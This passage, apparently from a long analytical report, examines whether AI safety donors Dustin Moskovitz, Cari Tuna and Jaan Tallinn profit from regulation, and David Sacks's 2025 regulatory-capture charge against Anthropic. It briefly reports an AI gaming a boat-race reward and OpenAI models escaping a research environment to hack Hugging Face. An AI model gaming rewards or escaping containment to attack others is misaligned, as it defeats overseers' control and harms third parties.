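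A better estimate starts from the price of a share. Faisal reports that early backers such as Notable Capital had made about 15 times their money by the listing, which implies a share price of roughly $5.50 in March 2025. At that price, $500 million represented about 90 million shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply a price of about $58 before the listing, which would have made those shares worth $5.2 billion. They were worth $7.5 billion at the listing price of $83 and $8.8 billion at the end of the first day of trading. Bass's figure was probably too high when he published it and about right two months later.

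The estimate assumes that whoever valued the gift used the March 2025 price. If they used an older, lower price, the couple gave away more shares than estimated, and the gift is now worth more. The nonprofit may also have sold some of the shares since.

### Which nonprofit holds them

Bass identified the recipient as Good Ventures Foundation, the obvious candidate because the couple have funded it for more than a decade. It is a little odd, then, that Levine would not name it, though he may have wanted to keep the foundation's investments private.

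The latest return in ProPublica's collection covers the year to June 2024, when the foundation had $7.94 billion in assets. That return could not include a gift made in 2025. Kindora, a website for fundraisers, uses a later return in its profile *Good Ventures Foundation*. The profile shows an unlabelled figure of $10.1 billion, which is probably total assets. Kindora assigns this return to fiscal year 2026, but it may cover the year to June 2025, because the listed grants include support for a research training programme in the winter of 2024–25.

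If so, the foundation grew by more than $2 billion in the year the couple gave away their Anthropic shares. A $500 million gift could be part of that growth, but other donations and rising markets could also explain all of it. Kindora does not list what the foundation owns, so Bass's identification is plausible but unproven.

Bass also claimed that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio, which looks doubtful. If the $10.1 billion included $500 million of Anthropic shares in mid-2025, the foundation had $9.6 billion of other assets. Added to those assets, the Anthropic shares would make up about 45% of the total at Bass's value of $7.7 billion, or 35% at $5.2 billion. They could still have come to more than half if the foundation's other investments fell, and even 35% is a very large holding in one company.

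Public records should eventually confirm Bass's account if it is right. A private foundation has to file an annual return that anyone can inspect. The form used for Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 requires schedules of the contributions the foundation received and the corporate stock it owns. If the foundation received the shares in early 2025, its return for the year to June 2025 should list them.

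Nonprofits differ in how much they disclose and, more relevant to the charge about regulation, in how freely they can lobby. US tax law penalises private foundations that lobby or spend money on elections, and Good Ventures Foundation stated in its 2022–23 return that it had done neither. The foundation can still pay for policy research and fellowships. A social welfare organisation, another type of US nonprofit, may lobby for a bill. Until the couple name the recipient, the public cannot tell whether profits from Anthropic could pay for lobbying. The couple's spokesman also has not said how many shares they gave, who decides when to sell them or whether the nonprofit has sold any.

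### Moskovitz on Anthropic

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, The New York Times published a statement in which Moskovitz, one of the company's first backers, sounded critical of it. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said. He also said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down. He had voiced similar worries in several social media posts. According to the article, he had already fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more commercial, and Anthropic was supposed to be different.

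The statement fits poorly with a plan to profit from regulation. An investor who hoped to use rules against Anthropic's rivals would want the rules to spare Anthropic, but Moskovitz asked it to slow down too. Other investors had just paid $83 a share expecting rapid growth, and a real slowdown would probably have lowered the price.

An industry-wide slowdown could still protect the leading companies and save them a great deal on computing power. For Anthropic to benefit, its competitors would have to slow down at least as much as it did, and the savings would have to outweigh the lost growth.

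The statement would have been stronger evidence before the gift. In 2023 Moskovitz would have risked lowering the value of his own shares, but by November 2026 the nonprofit would have borne any loss. He also did not use the occasion to address the accusation that Anthropic's success influences his giving. The couple's main answers to that accusation are still the 2023 promise and the gift.

Moskovitz's views on specific rules are easier to compare with Anthropic's interests than a general call to slow down. Longterm Wiki reports that he signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that he has supported safety evaluations of advanced models before their release. Anthropic would have to pass such evaluations too, and failing one could delay a product.

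### What the gift changed

The gift reduces the couple's retained fraction to zero. If a new law raised Anthropic's value by 1%, the estimated 90 million shares would gain about $75 million at the listing price, and Moskovitz and Tuna could not lawfully keep any of it. Before 2025, they could have kept such a gain, regardless of what they had told Politico.

Moskovitz's remaining fortune may even give him a reason to oppose rules that favour Anthropic. It comes largely from Facebook, now Meta, which competes with Anthropic in AI. It is unclear how much Meta stock he still has. Longterm Wiki credits him with about 2% of the company, but that stake would have been worth $32 billion in November 2025, when Coacci estimated his whole fortune at $10 billion. If he still owns a substantial amount, a law that helped Anthropic by burdening its rivals would cost him money.

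The share price still affects how much the couple can give. Good Ventures Foundation spent $377 million on charitable purposes in the year to June 2024. If it owns the Anthropic shares, a 1% rise in the price of that $7.5 billion holding would add $75 million, about a fifth of that year's charitable spending. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. For the Anthropic shares alone, that would be $375 million, about as much as the whole foundation gave in 2023–24.

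For some donors, a gain to their foundation would matter about as much as a gain to their personal fortune. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures. If they always meant to give the Anthropic money away too, moving the shares to a nonprofit changed their incentives less than it seems to. But in that case personal enrichment was never a good explanation of their advocacy, even when they owned the shares.

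The more plausible worry is that they want a larger budget for causes they care about. This could sway a donor who was unsure about a rule. It doesn't explain well why a donor would support a rule they thought would make AI more dangerous, since the budget is partly meant to reduce that danger. But a conflict of interest can also work without deliberate calculation, because people tend to think well of a company whose success pays for their life's work and may not notice it.

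The couple's reputation is still tied to Anthropic, even though their shares moved to a nonprofit. If people come to regard it as the company that made AI safe, its early backers will share the credit and probably find it easier to get policymakers in Washington to listen to them. They will also share the blame if it causes a disaster. This gives them reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but also to want strict rules for it.

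If the shares are in Good Ventures Foundation, the couple still decide what happens to them. Tuna is the foundation's president, Moskovitz is its secretary and treasurer, and they are two of its three directors. The gift would also have spread the conflict of interest to their grantees, because a fall in Anthropic's value would now reduce the money available for grants. Before the gift, the loss would have fallen on the couple, who could easily afford it.

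### The tax benefits

Giving shares away usually saves more tax than selling them and donating the cash. Good Ventures Foundation sold publicly traded securities for $2.01 billion in 2022–23, according to its tax return. Their recorded cost was $235 million, so the gain was almost $1.8 billion. A foundation pays a 1.39% tax on its net investment income, or about $25 million on a gain of that size. An individual paying the 20% federal capital gains rate would have owed about $355 million on the same gain.

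This saving increases what the nonprofit can spend and does not enrich the donor. A tax deduction does benefit the donor, by reducing the tax on their other income. When someone gives unlisted shares to a private foundation, US law generally limits the deduction to what the donor paid for them. If the shares go to a public charity, the donor can usually deduct their full market value, up to a limit based on income. For Moskovitz and Tuna, the type of nonprofit could therefore determine whether the deduction is around $9 million, on the earlier estimate of what Moskovitz paid, or up to $500 million.

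In either case, the deduction does not grow if the share price rises after the gift. The couple may have had a tax reason to want a high valuation in early 2025, but they have no tax reason to want Anthropic's value to rise now.

### Selling the shares, or using a blind trust

Selling the shares would have removed the remaining dependence on Anthropic's share price. The couple could have sold them and donated the cash, or the nonprofit could have sold them soon after receiving them. Any gain from regulation would then have gone to the new owners, without affecting the couple's giving budget.

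If the couple had sold their shares for $500 million in early 2025, the gain of about $7 billion by the time of the listing would have gone to the buyers instead of charity. Nobody could have known this at the time, and Anthropic might have failed. But a donor who expected it to do well had an honest reason to keep the shares for charity, even though the conflict of interest would continue. Selling was also harder in 2025 because Anthropic's shares had no public market.

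Holding so much of one company is risky for a grantmaker, which is a reason to sell apart from any conflict of interest. When Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, effective altruist causes lost a major source of money. Transformer reports that organisations hoping for donations from Anthropic's staff, including Coefficient Giving, still have FTX in mind.

Foundations sometimes sell all their shares in the company that made their founder rich. The Gates Foundation Trust sold its remaining Microsoft shares, worth around $3 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a news brief carried with The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. The sale came decades after Bill Gates started giving away his Microsoft fortune, so it shows that foundations can sell such shares, but not that they tend to do so quickly.

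The law probably will not force the nonprofit to sell its shares. US rules limit how much of a business a private foundation may own and give it five years to dispose of any excess it received as a gift. But they generally allow holdings of up to 2%, and 90 million shares are about 0.5% of Anthropic.

The nonprofit should soon find it easier to sell its Anthropic shares. The Associated Press reported that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and early investors often accept similar restrictions when a company goes public. Once any restriction on the nonprofit's shares ends, its directors will have to choose between keeping them, which might give it a larger budget, and selling them, which would separate it more cleanly from Anthropic. They would struggle to justify keeping the shares as a way to restrain the company, because Anthropic's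 ordinary shareholders have so little power over it.

A blind trust is another common remedy, especially for politicians. The owner hands investments to an independent trustee, who buys and sells without telling the owner what the trust contains. A blind trust would have done less than the gift to answer the charge of profiteering, because Moskovitz would still have received the profits. He would also have known that the trust initially held Anthropic shares, and could have followed their value in the news. Because owners know what they put in, US ethics rules for federal officials generally treat the original contents of a blind trust as a conflict of interest until the trustee has disposed of them.

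A blind trust has one advantage over a gift to one's own foundation, because someone else decides when to sell. The couple could gain the same advantage by giving independent directors control of the shares. Until the nonprofit is publicly named, outsiders cannot tell whether they have done so.

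## Jaan Tallinn: an investor who asks for training to stop

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round and, unlike Moskovitz and Tuna, has probably kept his shares. In December 2026, a few weeks after the company's listing, he called on governments to halt further AI training, which would stop Anthropic from building its next model. The charge that he seeks profit seems odd because his own investment depends on that work. How well this answers the charge depends on what he owns, where his money goes and whether he loses anything by calling for a halt.

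### From DeepMind to Anthropic

Tallinn doubted that AI could threaten humanity until a four-hour conversation in March 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He started investing in AI companies after that, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, based on a 2023 interview with him. He was an early backer of DeepMind, founded in 2010, and sat on its board until Google bought the company in 2014, which ended his investment. He later offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI, where he regularly met Dario Amodei, but in the end he put no money into it.

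Tallinn began his advocacy and helped found the Future of Life Institute before he owned any Anthropic shares. In November 2020, six months before Anthropic's Series A round, Kahn (2020) wrote in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat than any other technology investor. The shares could still have affected what he has advocated since.

Accounts differ on who suggested the Anthropic investment. Forbes.kz reports that Amodei approached Tallinn, while Semafor reports that Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Both could be true. Tallinn had doubts from the start. He liked the idea of a company focused on safety but worried that another competitor might speed up development, telling Semafor that "this is proliferation".

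Tallinn did not take a seat on Anthropic's board. He wanted someone he trusted there and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Some accounts describe Tallinn as a board observer, like Moskovitz.

### What he owns

Estimates of Tallinn's stake could easily be wrong by billions of dollars. Forbes.kz, retelling a Forbes article from late November 2026, credits Anthropic with making him a billionaire, which suggests a stake of at least hundreds of millions of dollars and probably more. Semafor had already called him a billionaire in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller, but Forbes specialises in estimating fortunes and is probably more reliable.

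The price of the first round suggests a larger figure. Suppose each $1 million invested in 2021 had become about $680 million by the listing, as in the earlier illustration of dilution. A $1 billion stake would then have cost only $1.5 million, which seems very little for the person who led a $124 million round. If Tallinn invested $10 million and sold nothing, his shares were worth nearly $7 billion. The growth figure and the $10 million are both assumptions, so the calculation only shows how large his stake might be.

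Tallinn probably still has most of his Anthropic stake. In an online discussion in 2025, someone asked whhe had managed to take any profits out of the company. He did not mention any, and replied that the difficulty of selling shares in private companies was a big constraint on his giving. In December 2026, Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* still described him as a major Anthropic investor. Both sources suggest he has kept his stake, though a share register would be stronger evidence.

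### What he has promised to give

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn publicly committed to giving money away each year from 2020 to 2024. The minimum for 2024 was 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. That price was $2,100, so he had pledged at least $42 million. According to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), he gave $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and software.

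Tallinn's record makes his promises easier to believe, but this pledge did not cover his Anthropic shares. Its size depended on the price of ether, and it ended in 2024. Tallinn said he would go on giving, and promised at least $10 million for a grant round in 2025. The Anthropic co-founders have been more specific, naming the percentage of their equity they will give away. Moskovitz and Tuna have gone further by handing over their shares.

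The fraction Tallinn has kept is therefore unknown. His grants in 2024 came to about 5% of a $1 billion stake, or less than 1% of a $7 billion one. He could not easily sell the shares at the time, so these percentages do not show that he is hoarding the money. He may also face a temporary ban on selling after the listing. If he is still giving around $50 million a year long after he is free to sell, critics will have a better case.

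### How the grants reach advocates

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks outside evaluators to recommend grants. Each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar to each applicant would do, and the estimate usually falls as the grant gets bigger. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the evaluators to show how much of his money he wants each to direct. Software combines these figures into a list of grants, which he can adjust before it is final.

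Twelve evaluators took part in the 2025 round, in three panels. They recommended $34.3 million, all of it from Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Much of this was for technical research, forecasting and protection against biological threats. Five policy and advocacy groups were to receive $4.9 million between them, about a seventh of the total:

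| Group | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 |
| Encode | $516,000 |
| Secure AI Project | $383,000 |

Tallinn pays for advocacy, and the sums involved make a profit motive at least possible. If his stake in Anthropic is worth $1 billion, a rule that raised the company's value by half a percent would gain him $5 million, enough to recover the whole $4.9 million.

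Outside evaluators make it harder for Tallinn's shares to influence his grants, but do not rule it out. Encode was to receive $504,000 on the advice of one three-person panel and only $12,000 on that of the main panel of six. Advocates' funding therefore depended heavily on how much money Tallinn entrusted to each panel. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, which is affiliated with one of the five groups.

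But the choice of groups does not look like an attempt to help Anthropic. MIRI argues for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, an unlikely cause for an investor who wants Anthropic to grow. Most of MIRI's grant was a promise to match other donations, so Tallinn would pay the full amount only if MIRI found other donors.

### Why he invests in what he fears

In the 2025 discussion, Tallinn described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He thought Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had followed much the same policy.

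In 2023 Tallinn explained his investments as a way to influence the companies. He had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, and told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". An AI company that depended on worried investors might listen to them instead of answering to ordinary venture capitalists, who mainly wanted growth.

By then he no longer thought this had worked. "Plan A failed," he said. The Future of Life Institute had just organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI work, and Anthropic had not signed it. Leading the company's Series A round had given Tallinn access to its founders, but evidently not enough influence to persuade them to sign. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained that companies were worried in private but avoided acting on it in public.

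He still thought Anthropic took safety more seriously than the other companies he had seen, and said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier. Nothing in the interview suggests that he was responsible for the delay.

In 2025 he made a different argument, that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money and that Anthropic would probably have started out with venture capital if he hadn't invested. By this reasoning, his investment did little to speed up AI, and the profits could pay for safety work.

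The two explanations are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic would have turned out much the same without his money, then displacing careless investors did little to make it safer. He could reply that investors affect a company's character more than its speed, but that effect probably faded too once much larger investors were supplying nearly all of Anthropic's money.

Tallinn also said that the world would need his philanthropy more if AI advanced quickly. This makes AI shares a kind of insurance. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, a donor might choose between ordinary investments worth $100 million in either case and AI shares worth $150 million if progress is fast and $50 million if it is slow. Both options are worth $100 million on average. But if each dollar does twice as much good when progress is fast, the AI shares do about 17% more good on average.

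The reasoning is sound if the donor can sell the shares in time. Tallinn admitted that investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds does not work well if dangerous AI arrives very soon. The listing has reduced that problem.

### What critics told him in 2025

Another participant in the discussion had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of the company's plans or take part in work that he thought would increase the danger. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic. Outsiders make essentially the same complaint about the AI safety donors, but he shared the donors' fears and had the same opportunity to invest.

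Tallinn accepted much of the criticism. He said he had hesitated at the time over signalling approval, and had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI. But when he imagined a world in which he had declined, it did not seem obviously better. He added that the difference might still become apparent.

One critic suggested that investing also makes it socially harder to speak out against a company later. Tallinn still criticised Anthropic in 2023 and called for training to stop in 2026. His investment could nonetheless have softened or delayed his criticism, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Speaking out had also become easier by late 2026, when Anthropic was losing allies who had helped to build it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The same critic proposed that Tallinn publish his concerns about an AI company before investing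 in it. People thinking of working there would then know what to watch for, and its executives would find the warnings harder to ignore.

Critics also argued that the investment had sped up AI. They said Tallinn and Moskovitz could have joined others in refusing to support another company that wanted to build very powerful AI, and that without their backing Anthropic might have struggled to recruit people who cared about safety. Tallinn replied that Anthropic would have raised the same amount anyway, perhaps at a better price. He conceded that trusted investors may have helped it recruit at the beginning, and he thought the founders had not wanted venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy.

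These concessions weaken his case. If the founders preferred money from people like Tallinn, he was giving them something venture capitalists could not, and another investor would not have fully replaced him. He is probably right that Anthropic would have existed without him. It is much less clear that it would have attracted the same staff, or the same goodwill among people worried about AI. Tallinn agreed that nobody can be sure whether the safety work he funds makes up for the competition his investments encourage.

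The criticism most relevant to the charge about regulation was that Tallinn's grants were too gentle. His published priorities included labels for AI-generated content, certification of data centres, limits on the speed of AI development and a global off-switch. The critic thought most of these would put little pressure on AI companies, and that some might even suit the largest ones, which could go along with complicated procedures and undermine them later. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and that he had passed the comments on to the people drafting one.

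This is close to the raising-rivals'-costs theory, though it came from someone who wanted tougher regulation. A demand to stop training altogether is a better answer to it than grants for data-centre certification, because a halt would involve no procedure for a large company to master.

### The call for a moratorium

Tallinn made that demand in an interview with the BBC in early December 2026. Dina reported that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people lost control of AI. He was most concerned that companies are using AI to build more capable AI, which he thought could lead to models that improve themselves without human involvement. "That process needs to stop," he said. Existing models could stay in use during the moratorium.

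He also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, calling it a step in the right direction. This is stronger evidence against the charge than his support for a moratorium, which would bind Anthropic's rivals too. The blocked release cost Anthropic sales and left its rivals free to launch their own models, so an investor trying to raise rivals' costs would be unlikely to praise it.

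The BBC reported two familiar objections to warnings like this from the AI industry. Some critics think the biggest developers want rules to protect their lead. Others think frightening predictions are a form of advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The advertising theory explains talk of extinction better than it explains a call to stop building the product. Anthropic was about to join the Nasdaq-100, a major stock index, and a shareholder who wanted to raise the share price could have described how powerful its models were without calling for a halt.

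### Does arguing against one's own interest answer the charge?

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they sometimes admit one that would have seriously harmed the speaker's own interests, because people rarely make up such statements. Tallinn's defenders can likewise argue that he is sincere in asking for training to stop because a stop would hurt his investments, but this argument works only if he expected a real loss.

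A government-enforced moratorium would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal, because the company's valuation depends on growth that existing models are unlikely to deliver. They might recover some of the loss, because Anthropic would save the cost of training new models and no competitor could overtake it with a better one. But its closest rivals would keep their models too, and companies tend to compete on price when they can no longer compete on quality.

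The effect on Anthropic would depend on the rule's design. In 2023 Tallinn wanted governments to limit the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Such a cap would hold back the leading companies while smaller ones caught up. Tallinn's later proposal, a ban on all further training, would hold back the smaller companies too, so it would better protect the leaders' position. It would restrict AI development more, but might leave Anthropic better off relative to its weaker competitors. If only American companies had to stop, foreign developers would catch up and Anthropic would lose its lead as well as its growth.

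An investor loses almost nothing by proposing a policy that would ruin him if nobody is going to adopt it. Suppose Tallinn has $1 billion of shares, a moratorium would halve their value, and his interview made one more likely by one chance in a million. His expected loss from the interview would be $500. Economists would call this cheap talk, meaning a statement that costs the speaker almost nothing whether or not it is sincere.

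A moratorium on training was still unlikely in December 2026, but less so than in 2023. The US government had shown it was willing to block a model, and AI companies were already debating how to limit training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits for the whole industry in November. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, had just published a reply arguing that a limit based only on how well a model predicts text could push companies towards riskier kinds of training.

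If an interview has almost no chance of changing the law, it also has almost no chance of making Tallinn richer, so critics would have to look for a profit motive in his grants, which pay people to work on policy full time. His support for MIRI is better evidence of sincerity than anything he told the BBC, because he offered more than a million dollars to a group that wants to stop companies like Anthropic from building more powerful models.

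If a moratorium cut the value of his AI shares, Tallinn would feel the loss less than its size suggests. He owns the shares partly because he expects to need more money if AI advances quickly. A successful moratorium would shrink his fortune but also reduce his need for it, so as a philanthropist he might consider himself better off. This is a poor reason to think him insincere, since it assumes that he wants the money for safety work.

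Tallinn's call for a halt is also weak evidence of his judgment on other matters. Someone can sincerely want all training to stop and still be too generous to a company he partly owns when comparing it with other AI companies. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen". He may well have been right, and he added that he was not sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work. But he owned shares in Anthropic, and a legislator who heard the comparison would need to know that.

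## The 2025 accusation that Anthropic uses fear to capture regulation

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic itself of using fear to capture regulation. This accusation depends on fewer claims than the charge against the donors, because Anthropic lobbies in its own name and would benefit directly from any rule that raised its value. Every company has an interest in the rules it asks for, so the argument was mostly about whether Anthropic was exaggerating a danger to get them.

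### A week in October

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, co-founded Anthropic and is its head of policy. On 13 October he published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. In it, he compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark wrote, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature", and some people are spending huge sums to convince everyone that it is only clothes.

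Clark was optimistic about how far the technology would go but also "deeply afraid". He said Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool, and AI systems had begun to write parts of the software used to build their successors. He also recalled a 2016 experiment from when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. An AI that was supposed to win a boat race instead circled endlessly, setting its boat on fire and never finishing, because it scored more points by hitting the same target over and over.

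His policy requests were mild. He wanted the public to make AI companies disclose more, such as economic data for people worried about jobs and details of misbehaving models for people worried about control. He did not name a bill or propose licences.

The next day Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was making four claims: that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, that it does so to shape regulation, that it is the main cause of state AI laws, and that those laws harm start-ups.

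Clark replied on X that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and on the need for a federal standard, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. He also spoke to the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee for *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), published on 15 October. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said that simple rules now could prevent the kind of restrictive reaction that nuclear power suffered.

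Sacks denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for use across the government. He said the company had chosen to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025). In a longer version of the reply, published by CryptoRank, he also told the company not to "whine to the media".

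On 20 October Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a large donor to the Democratic Party, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company, so he too had a conflict of interest. Sacks put little emphasis on this and instead dismissed Hoffman as a funder of "dirty tricks" against President Trump, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

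Sacks added that the real issue was Anthropic's plan to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states, a remark quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. This accusation differs from regulatory capture, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A company that captures regulation wants an advantage over its competitors, while one that uses regulation to promote left-wing politics might do so at its own expense.

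### What Amodei said in reply

Amodei published a statement on 21 October without naming Sacks. Much of it listed where Anthropic and the administration agreed. The company had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War and was offering Claude to federal agencies for $1. It had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and supported the president's efforts to expand energy production. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic hired both Republicans and Democrats and had former senior Trump officials on an advisory council.

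When the Action Plan came out, Anthropic agreed with parts of it. The company welcomed faster permits for data centres and power supplies, but said the country still needed strict controls on chip exports and rules on transparency. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris for president and had missed a White House dinner for technology executives in September. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* adds that the company reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance. Sacks therefore had some reason to call Anthropic an opponent, but none of these things would obviously raise its share price.

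Amodei counted only one disagreement over legislation. Earlier in 2025, Republicans had proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. This was a form of preemption, a federal measure that stops states from enforcing their own rules. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

### Whether the danger is exaggerated

Two months before the dispute, Sacks had argued that humans were still in control, according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported his argument that AI was improving gradually, that several companies were competing, and that the predictions of mass unemployment and extinction had turned out to be wrong.

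Clark would not have disputed much of this as a description of 2025. He feared what would happen once AI could substantially improve itself, and a few years of gradual progress is weak evidence about that. Sacks's view was also closer to Clark's than his post suggested. Earlier that year, the hosts of *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, had agreed that AI might threaten human existence, though they thought the danger had not yet arrived.

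Events since then have supported Clark, at least on how unpredictable the systems are. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). OpenAI is a competitor with no reason to help Anthropic's publicity, so the incident is better evidence than Anthropic's reports about its own models, though it does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe.

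### Whether the fear is a strategy

The best evidence for a strategy is Clark's own essay, which clearly shows Anthropic's head of policy thinking about how fear affects legislation. Near the end, he wrote that the public debate could lead to far more drastic policies than any then in force, and that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He thought the company's best chance was to tell many more people what it was worried about.

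Sacks's allies later collected more examples. In April 2026 MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, cited a March podcast in which Clark said Anthropic published research for government officials, among others. Clark was answering a question about how the company could spread its approach to safety, which would be of little use if competitors ignored it. The site also cited Amodei's complaint that governments had regulated AI too little because the public was not aware enough of the risks.

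These quotations show that Anthropic wants to persuade people and thinks about how to do it. Any organisation that believes in a danger does the same, so they are weak evidence of whether the company is sincere.

The timing of Clark and Amodei's warnings is more useful evidence of their sincerity. They were already writing about the boat in 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed, when they had no closed-source business to protect. Albergotti, a longtime technology reporter, concluded that the two "aren't faking it". Even Liron Shapira, a safety commentator who thinks Anthropic should not be building AI, agreed that its employees were genuinely worried.

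The dispute was also risky for Anthropic, because AI companies that fell out with the administration could, as Axios noted, lose government contracts and influence over policy. A cynical company might still have taken that risk for a valuable enough rule, but the rule Anthropic had just supported mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans. In *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings*, Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested another reason for the hostility. When one large company accepts regulation, she said, the rest of the industry looks selfish for refusing it.

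In March 2026 Sacks cited Anthropic's hiring as further evidence. In a post that drew nearly 60 million views, he wrote that President Biden's AI staff had gone to work for the company as soon as the administration ended, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). By mid-2025 Anthropic had hired two of Biden's AI staff and one adviser, along with Republican policy staff. Companies often hire former officials to gain influence over regulation. But the Biden hires were unlikely to have much influence in Trump's White House, and Sacks did not identify a rule that any of them had obtained for Anthropic.

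### Whether Anthropic caused the state laws

Anthropic did help pass California's SB 53, a transparency law for the largest AI developers, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed at the end of September 2025. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that no other major AI company had publicly supported the bill. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for smaller companies. Anthropic therefore influenced the text as well as the vote, and no one has shown that the fellows in congressional offices had that much influence.

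But Sacks had called Anthropic the main cause of regulation across the states. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, supported him by accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make laws for the whole country. Neither showed that Anthropic had started the California bill, or that legislators elsewhere were following its lead.

Gizmodo looked at the claim and found little evidence for it. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the first. At that rate it would spend $3.6 million in a year, which is small compared with the lobbying budgets of the largest technology companies. The figures appear to cover only federal lobbying, not lobbying of state governments. OpenAI and Meta had not campaigned for SB 53, but both spoke well of it after it passed.

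Anthropic had also opposed a similar California bill the year before, according to Gizmodo, which counts against the claim that it was driving a frenzy of state regulation. A critic could reply that it was waiting for a bill that suited it better, and the exemption it proposed in 2025 shows it cared about the details. Whether those details suited Anthropic or its smaller competitors depends on how the law works.

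The Senate vote is harder to attribute to Anthropic. Many organisations had opposed the moratorium on state laws, and 99 senators, most with no particular tie to the company, voted to remove it.

### The federal standard

Both sides said they wanted one national policy. Sacks thought a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American companies down and help China. Amodei agreed that a uniform federal approach was better and said he had proposed one months earlier. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that Amodei had spoken in September in support of the administration's relaxed approach to regulation.

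Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about what should happen until Congress acted. Sacks considered a period without state or federal rules acceptable and perhaps desirable, while Anthropic wanted above all to avoid one. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" because it would have stopped the states from regulating AI without putting anything in place of their rules, and said AI was moving too fast to wait. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) described the White House's approach as unwinding federal safety work and letting companies build.

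Anthropic's stated preference for a federal standard reasonably answers the charge that it wants fifty sets of rules, but does little to answer the charge of capture. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would do better with one national law than with a few state laws, because the national law would reach every rival. Anthropic's critics would have to look at what it wanted the federal standard to contain.

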